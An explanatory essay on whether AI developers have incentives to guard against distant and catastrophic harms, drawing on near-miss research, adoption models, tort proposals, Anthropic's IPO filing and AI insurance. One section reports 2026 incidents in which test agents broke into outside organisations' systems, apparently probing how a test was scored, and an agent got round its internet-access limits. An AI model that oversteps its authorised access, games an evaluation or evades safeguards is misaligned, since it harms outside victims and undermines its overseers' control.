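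Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a study by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of data on US carriers from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category known to have caused accidents, but tended to miss the lessons of other near misses. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines jet made a steep, fast approach to a short runway in Burbank, California, which was risky but had worked before. The jet crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station.

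Near misses for an unprecedented catastrophe are the kind that airlines tended to overlook, because they involve a danger that has not yet caused an accident. AI companies may be more alert to them, since some of their staff study catastrophic risks full time. But a near miss can also go undetected. If someone got useful advice on a pathogen from a chatbot and then lost interest, the developer might never learn how close it had come to contributing to a catastrophe.

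Counts of near misses are hard to interpret even when organisations collect them. In one month of data from four airports, two aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 5 times in 16,433 encounters at Memphis and 8 times in 148,883 at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport. The rate at Memphis was almost six times as high, but this could reflect either greater danger or greater skill at moving aircraft close together. Reporting also varies. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Madsen's research on two decades of unmanned NASA flights, which found that near misses were less likely to be reported when NASA put less emphasis on safety. A fall in reported near misses can therefore mean that an organisation has become less safe.

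### Waiting for evidence or learning from use

If there is little evidence so far about a technology's dangers, society could delay adopting it until more is known. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled when that makes sense. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm pupils.

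In a simplified form of their rule, a sector should adopt the technology only when its yearly gain is greater than

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × *K*

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is. *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and *K* is the loss if it can't.

Suppose *μ* is 10%, *λ* is 5%, *η* is 50% and *K* is $1 trillion. The expected cost of adoption is $2.5 billion a year, so a sector that would gain $2 billion a year should wait. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, which reaches 8% after about five years. The expected cost is then $2 billion, and adoption becomes worthwhile. A company that expected to bear only a fifth of the loss would put its cost at $500 million a year and adopt immediately. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise conclude that firms adopt too fast when they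 bear only part of the damage.

The example keeps the possible loss fixed, but in the full model the loss grows with the technology's abilities. So if a disaster would do large damage, faster improvement in the technology can justify slower adoption. Most of the benefits come in the future, so a short delay loses little of them, while the harm from being trapped grows each year. The paper considers slowing firms down with taxes that differ between sectors, or with a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. It presents these results as a first attempt that depends on its assumptions.

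Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto reaches a different conclusion in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). He assumes that regulators discover harms only by observing AI in use, so they learn nothing by delaying adoption. In the example above, *μ* would stay at 10% for as long as nobody used the technology, and the sector would never adopt it. Faster adoption brings the benefits sooner and also reveals harms, so that regulators can respond. The argument is stronger if society can reverse the adoption.

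The disagreement is about whether people learn about a technology's harms as time passes or as the technology is used. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the speed of learning does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. They assume this for simplicity, but defend it by arguing that people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, an account of Gans's work by Economic Policy, the journal that published it, stresses the opposite case, in which people can assess harms only outside the laboratory.

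Gans's assumption seems to suit slow harms better than catastrophes. Researchers could hardly have discovered whether people become dependent on chatbots without letting people use them, and a few months of moderate use is unlikely to do irreversible damage to most users. But wide use might reveal the danger of a catastrophe only by causing the catastrophe. A release to a small group could be a compromise, but only if the danger has milder forms that would show up there first.

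### What AI companies did after agents broke into outside systems

In 2026, AI agents from two leading developers broke into other organisations' computer systems. The worst known case came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

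The victims suffered real break-ins, but for society these were closer to near misses, because the same skills could do far more damage elsewhere. The table shows the main responses.

| What happened | What the company did | When |
|---|---|---|
| On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Paused training that prepared its latest models for release, for two weeks | Announced 18 August |
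| OpenAI could not rule out that its next model had critical hacking abilities | Kept its largest planned training run on hold | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | Halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Reported 31 August |
| On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training | Stopped that run, then said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools | By 25 September |
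| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | Shelved a release planned for October | Reported 28 September |

OpenAI described the August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India covered the September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters covered the shelved model in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

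These responses are evidence against the claim that companies act only after large losses. OpenAI announced its first pause within a month of identifying its agents, and the September pause came within five days of an incident. DuPont, by contrast, carried on for decades after finding its chemical in local tap water. The AI companies also gave up time, which is very valuable to a developer with close competitors.

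However, the break-ins were easy to notice and trace. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. Computer break-ins are also a familiar danger with a long history of damage, and airlines learned from near misses of this kind. An agent that ignores its limits is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, as customers of Replit and PocketOS discovered. OpenAI therefore had ordinary commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The incidents are weaker evidence of how a company would treat a danger that only its own staff knew about and that customers would not mind.

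The incidents also support the view that people can learn about some dangers without mass adoption, because they happened in tests and training, before the companies had widely sold the agents involved. But the tests themselves harmed outsiders.

The August pauses were short. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. The next incident came less than three weeks later. In September OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This condition is more demanding than a fixed number of weeks, but OpenAI itself decides when it has met it.

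OpenAI bore most of the burden of its own delays, though customers also had to wait for better models. If a new model is worth $10 billion to its developer, a two-week delay at a discount rate of 15% costs the developer about $54 million. The cost could be much higher if customers switched to a competitor in the meantime. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in it had done nothing to invite. A pause reduces the chance of another incident but does not by itself compensate the victims of the last one.

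### Charging companies for the catastrophe they risked

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that ordinary damages cannot deter the worst disasters, because no company could pay for them and the courts might not survive to order payment. He therefore proposes that courts penalize developers before such a disaster happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, the developer would pay compensation for that harm plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked.

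A simple version of the calculation spreads the expected catastrophic loss over the smaller cases that are likely to reach court:

punitive damages in each case = *P* × *H* / *N*

Here *P* is the probability of catastrophe that the developer created, *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do, and *N* is the expected number of smaller cases. If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected loss is $100 million. If five smaller cases are expected, the developer would pay an extra $20 million in each.

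This would largely remove the effect of delay. At a discount rate of 15%, a $100 million bill is worth about $76 million today if due in two years, but only about $6 million if due in twenty. A $30 million precaution that halved both the catastrophic risk and the number of smaller cases would save the developer about $38 million if the bill were due in two years, and about $3 million if it were due in twenty.

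American law restricts the punitive damages that Weil proposes. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A $20 million punitive award for a smaller accident that did $500,000 of damage would be 40 times the compensation. An earlier case, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), is more helpful to Weil. The Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm.

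The proposal could also encourage companies to prevent or hide the smaller accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, a developer that fears its agents might one day disable a country's power supply could train them to avoid the minor break-ins that lead to lawsuits, while leaving the underlying tendency in place. The developer would pay less in damages, and the public would lose the warnings those break-ins provide.

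Weil proposes adjusting punitive damages according to how closely the two risks move together, which economists call elasticity. The damages should be large if measures that cut the smaller harms by 10% would also cut the risk of catastrophe by 8%, and small if they would cut it by only 1%. This gives a developer more reason to address the causes that minor accidents share with a catastrophe, but little extra reason to suppress minor accidents for their own sake.

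This reply deals with avoidance better than with concealment. A developer that faces a $20 million penalty has more reason to settle quietly with a victim, or not to investigate a strange event in its logs. A legislature could counter this by reducing the penalty for companies that report incidents promptly and raising it for those that hide them. Chemical companies sent 11,000 reports under the 1991 amnesty, which suggests such a discount could work. But nobody has a claim after a near miss that injures no one, and if a catastrophe came without any smaller case before it, the scheme would have collected nothing.

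A court would also need a figure for *P*, which it could not get from a clean record. If a jury used 1%, the upper limit from 300 clean model-years, the expected loss in the example would be $100 billion. If it used the estimate of one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $100 million. Both probabilities are consistent with the record, so the jury would have to rely on experts, and the developer's staff would probably know more about the model than anyone the victim could hire.

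## What prospectuses, share prices and insurance policies show

Investors and insurers have money at stake over periods longer than a product launch, so their behaviour is a good test of whether distant harm already costs AI companies money. Developers must state their own view of their risks when they offer shares to the public. A US company does this in a registration statement, Form S-1, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and buyers receive most of it as a prospectus. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

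### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The filing for SpaceX, which went public in June, had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250 (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. It also wrote that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate (summarised in NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

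The filing covers slow harms too. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning that regular use could affect "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" in ways that "are not yet fully understood". Anthropic added that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it. It also warned that a serious accident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. Klein and Leffler described the same problem among firms that buyers can't tell apart.

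These statements show that Anthropic is aware of the dangers, but they also protect it. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its registration statement, and a specific warning is one of the best defences if the risk later materialises. An extra page of warnings costs almost nothing, so lawyers have good reason to include it. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, accuses Anthropic of playing the danger down, because the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary business matters.

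None of the warnings quoted here includes a probability, an amount or a date, partly because of accounting rules. A US company must record a liability once a loss is probable and the company can estimate it, which is why Meta took a charge of about $10 billion when it settled with the states. A decline in users' judgement that nobody has measured meets neither condition. Anthropic, by contrast, could tell investors almost exactly how much it had promised to spend on computing.

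The warning about mental health could still cost Anthropic money. A user who sued in 2040 might quote it as evidence that the company knew of the possibility in 2026.

### Why owners of a trillion-dollar company might fear distant losses

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding, or about $1.5 trillion including staff options and similar claims. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. These results are too weak to explain either valuation. Buyers are paying for what they expect Anthropic to earn in the 2030s and 2040s, so anything that threatens those earnings should worry them now. This is a serious objection to the idea that delay weakens the incentive for safety.

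Suppose Anthropic earns $4 billion next year, roughly four times its second-quarter operating profit, and investors discount at 10%. If the profit never grew, the company would be worth $40 billion, less than 3% of its $1.5 trillion price. The full price would be justified if, for example, profit grew by about 53% a year until it reached about $187 billion in the tenth year, and by 4% a year after that. About 84% of the company's value would then come from profits after the tenth year, and about 48% from profits after the twentieth. A hidden danger with a 1% chance of destroying the business twenty years from now would cost the owners about $7 billion today.

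The objection holds even if no one keeps the shares for twenty years. An investor who plans to sell next year wants a good price from the next buyer, who will also consider later profits. If investors are well informed, a distant danger can therefore lower a company's share price even in a market full of short-term traders.

Managers under pressure over the share price may still make the short-sighted cuts that Stein described. Anthropic's seven co-founders are unusually well protected from that pressure. A company they control holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so no hostile bidder or angry shareholders can remove them. They also have a great deal to lose, because each kept more than 237 million shares, worth almost $20 billion, after selling about 3.4 million in the offering, worth $280 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

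### Lock-ups and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

A lock-up is an agreement that stops existing holders from selling their shares for a fixed time after a listing. Anthropic's founders must keep most of their shares for up to a year, but Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that they may transfer up to 29% after about six months. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that for later sales they need a plan that fixes the price and date in advance, and that many must wait 60 days before their plan takes effect.

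These rules are meant to prevent a rush of sales and discourage insider trading. They do little to make anyone bear the consequences of a slow harm. Asbestosis took at least ten years to develop, and an Anthropic employee who helped release a model in 2026 could sell every share long before a comparably slow injury appeared. The founders may well keep theirs much longer, but the lock-up doesn't require them to.

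The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more directly connected to safety. Its five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and elect four of the seven directors. They can remove those directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The board has a safety and risk committee, which consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official when Anthropic filed (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026)). Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

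Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested this might lead some investors to discount the stock. The company warns that its decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. It would not need to warn of a long-term conflict if concern for distant profits were enough to make a company safe. The founders may also simply have wanted to keep control, as many founders do. Either way, if Anthropic turns down profits for safety, that will be better evidence of its leaders' priorities than of the incentives of an ordinary shareholder-owned company.

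Even founders whom nobody can remove must meet their company's financial commitments. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion. With $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, it can comfortably afford the first few years. After that it needs rapid growth, and a long pause for safety would be much harder to finance.

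### What a share price leaves out

The earlier $7 billion figure is based on the assumption that the danger, if it materialised, would destroy the business. A harm lowers a share price only to the extent that investors expect someone to trace it to the company and the company to lose money as a result, through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. If a chatbot gradually weakened its users' judgement and investors saw a 5% chance that anyone would prove it, the same danger would lower the company's value by about $350 million instead of $7 billion. The share price would also include the profits that the harmful product would continue to earn in the other 95% of cases. Tobacco shares, for example, outperformed the American market for more than a century, even though cigarettes were killing smokers throughout that time.

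Analysts seem to reason in the same way. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes calls AI that acts outside its instructions a real investment risk, which could affect shareholders through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment or lost trust among business customers. The list leaves out harms that cause none of these things, which is reasonable for an investor.

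If an accident did $10 trillion of damage, the owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion could lose at most 15% of that amount. Victims would probably recover far less than $1.5 trillion, because the shares would collapse on the news and suppliers would claim the same cash. The share price contains no information about the risk of human extinction. Mowshowitz jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. So would every other investment, which means an investor who expected extinction could not profit by selling Anthropic.

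The first weeks of trading offer little evidence of whether investors discount the shares for slow harm. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, so 93 pages of warnings did not deter buyers. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares then fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December. That rise added about $640 billion to the company's market value in just over a week. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* attributes the early weakness to fears that insiders would sell, during a wider fall in technology shares. No news of comparable importance had emerged about Claude's long-term effects. With price movements this large, nobody could detect a discount of even $7 billion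 for slow harm.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November. The same day, MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* listed among its headlines a statement by chief executive Dario Amodei that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next model from November to January to improve safety and security. The rise does not show that investors reward caution, because MarketBeat also listed a higher forecast of Anthropic's revenue and the prospect of purchases by index funds, and it classed the delay as bad news. By the same arithmetic as for OpenAI's two-week pause, a six-week delay to a $10 billion model costs about $160 million, or roughly 0.01% of the company's value. Unless customers left in the meantime, investors therefore had little reason to react to the delay.

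### Policies that follow the injury and policies that follow the claim

Insurers study particular risks more closely than most shareholders do, but how far ahead they look depends on the type of policy. An occurrence policy covers injury that happens during the policy year, no matter when the victim claims. A claims-made policy covers claims that victims bring during the policy year, usually only if the events behind them happened after an agreed starting date.

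Suppose a chatbot injures a user in 2030, and she discovers the cause and sues in 2045.

| Type of policy | Insurer that pays | Latest evidence it could use to set the premium |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The developer's insurer in 2030 | 2030 |
| Claims-made | The developer's insurer in 2045 | 2045 |

An occurrence policy gives the insurer a reason to consider distant claims, because it can't raise the premium later. If it expects a claim, it has to charge more in 2030, when the developer can still change its product. But an insurer that fails to foresee the harm can lose heavily. Suppose an insurer had sold policies to asbestos users in 1950 for $10,000 each and invested the money at 5%. By 1980 each premium would have grown to about $43,000. If one policy in twelve led to a $500,000 claim, the insurer would roughly break even. If one in six did, it would have only about half of what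 it owed.

Asbestos claims reached back to policies sold decades earlier. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that insurers could have to pay under every policy in force between a worker's first exposure and the appearance of his disease. Insurers responded to such long-delayed liability by moving towards claims-made policies, which cover claims made while the policy is in force. Insurers of American doctors had begun to switch in the mid-1970s, and a claims-made version of the standard business liability policy followed in 1986. Most businesses kept the occurrence version, which covers harm that happens during the policy period even if the claim comes later.

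Claims-made cover is easier to price because the insurer needs to predict only the next year's claims. For the same reason, it gives a company almost no warning about slow harm. The 2030 premium would reflect the lawsuits the insurer expected that year, and the injured user's claim would not affect the premium for another fifteen years. If the developer had closed in 2040 without buying an extension for late claims, no policy would cover her claim.

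### The collapse of pollution cover in 1984

An insurance market can fail when the law changes faster than insurers can measure the risk, as happened with gradual pollution. In the early 1970s American insurers stopped covering pollution under ordinary business policies unless it was "sudden and accidental". Companies could buy separate cover for slow leaks, normally on a claims-made basis, and by the early 1980s several dozen insurers were competing to sell it.

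The Superfund law of 1980 then applied even to waste that companies had buried legally decades earlier, and one company could owe the full cost of cleaning up a site that many had polluted. Some state courts also decided that "sudden and accidental" included leaks that had continued for years, if the policyholder had not expected them. Insurers were liable under old policies for a risk they thought they had excluded, and had no reliable way to price new ones. Around 1984 the reinsurers, who insure the insurers, withdrew their support, and most sellers of pollution policies left the market. By 1986 the standard business policy excluded nearly all pollution.

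The market for the separate policies failed even though most were claims-made, which limited the insurer's commitment to a year. Federal rules still required operators of landfills and similar waste sites to show that they could pay $3 million for a gradual leak. Many could no longer buy the insurance, and in 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency began to accept guarantees from their parent companies instead. Insurers later returned with narrower policies for individual sites that they could inspect. A chatbot that has a small effect on each of millions of people gives insurers no comparable site to inspect.

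### AI exclusions and the new AI policies

Insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies before anyone has had to pay for a large AI disaster. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude injuries and damage involving generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader clause for policies that protect directors and professional firms, which would exclude almost any claim arising from the use or development of AI. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to a press report cited in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS calls this regulation by withdrawal, because insurers are refusing the risk when they could be setting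 safety standards for it.

Developers face the same shortage. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of "the insurance industry in the aggregate", and that it may be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms or at all (National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). In October 2025 OpenAI reportedly had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits (The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*). That cover is less than 3% of the $12.7 billion that Meta owes the states.

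A lack of insurance does not necessarily make a developer careless, because a company that must pay its own damages has more reason to prevent them than one whose insurer pays and never inspects it. But an uninsured developer has no yearly premium, from which it might have learned about a distant risk.

Some insurers do sell cover for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018, with policies that pay when a system fails to reach an agreed level of performance. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers legal claims and losses caused by an AI tool performing worse than expected. For example, if the accuracy of a company's chatbot fell from 95% in the initial assessment to 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting damage.

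This works well for faults that show up quickly. It would not help a user who became dependent on a chatbot that worked as its maker had promised. Technology liability policies also tend to last only a year. CyberCube, which models computer risks for insurers, writes in *cyber insurance in the age of claude mythos* that the question in the industry is how wrong an insurer could be over a 12-month policy before it can change the price. An insurer focused on that question has no reason to pay for a ten-year study of how chatbots affect their users.

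### Compulsory cover for catastrophes

Cristian Trout, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that governments should require leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes. His employer sells AI insurance and could profit from such a law, but the argument can be judged on its merits. He reasons that insurance can make customers more careful when their own incentives are too weak. Their incentives may be weak because they could not pay for a disaster, face pressure from competitors, or underestimate events they have never seen. All three reasons probably apply to AI developers.

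A post by LawAI, a legal research institute, makes a similar case with fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours, but gains nothing from their safety and so spends too little. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money whenever a fire does not spread, so it has reason to pay for precautions that no single owner would buy.

Trout would limit the requirement to catastrophes and leave routine accidents to the ordinary market. He prefers a specialised insurer or a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary, because the loss would stay within the same company. American nuclear operators set up a mutual in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, and it bases its premiums partly on the results of safety inspections.

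Suppose five developers form a mutual that covers losses of up to $100 billion, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a loss that large. Each would pay a premium of about $100 million a year. A developer that halved its risk, and could prove it to the mutual, would save $50 million a year from the next renewal, so it would see the benefit of a precaution even if the harm it prevented were years away. If one member caused a $100 billion loss, each of the five might have to contribute $20 billion. They would therefore have good reason to inspect one another, and they would have more expertise to do so than any outside insurer. But they would also be competitors with secrets to protect, and might agree on lenient inspections that suited them all.

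The premium depends on the 0.1%, which insurers can't estimate from a clean record. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study law and cybersecurity, doubt that insurers would find it another way. They argue that cyber insurers mostly did not improve companies' computer security, although many experts had expected them to, much as Trout hopes AI insurers will improve safety. Insurers had little data on which precautions worked, the attacks kept changing, and an insurer that asked probing questions could lose the customer to one that did not. Lawyers who managed the response to a breach often discouraged written reports that victims might use in court, so insurers learned less from each attack than they could have.

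The history of cyber insurance offers some encouragement. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, insurers began to require basic precautions such as a second login step. Semafor reports that they also raised premiums, narrowed their cover and made more use of data, and suggests this approach as a model for AI. But cyber insurers learned from thousands of attacks, each small enough for the industry to survive. A catastrophe insurer for AI would have to set its first premiums without any such losses to learn from, and the first catastrophe might bankrupt it before it could correct them.

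A law requiring insurance would remove one of the difficulties that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, because developers could not go without cover, and a single mutual would have no rival asking easier questions. It would also let the insurer force a developer to stop by refusing cover, a power that regulators seldom give to a private body. But the requirement might not last. When insurers stopped covering pollution, the government relaxed its insurance requirement so that most waste companies could meet it another way. A government that regarded its AI developers as vital to the economy would probably do the same even more quickly.
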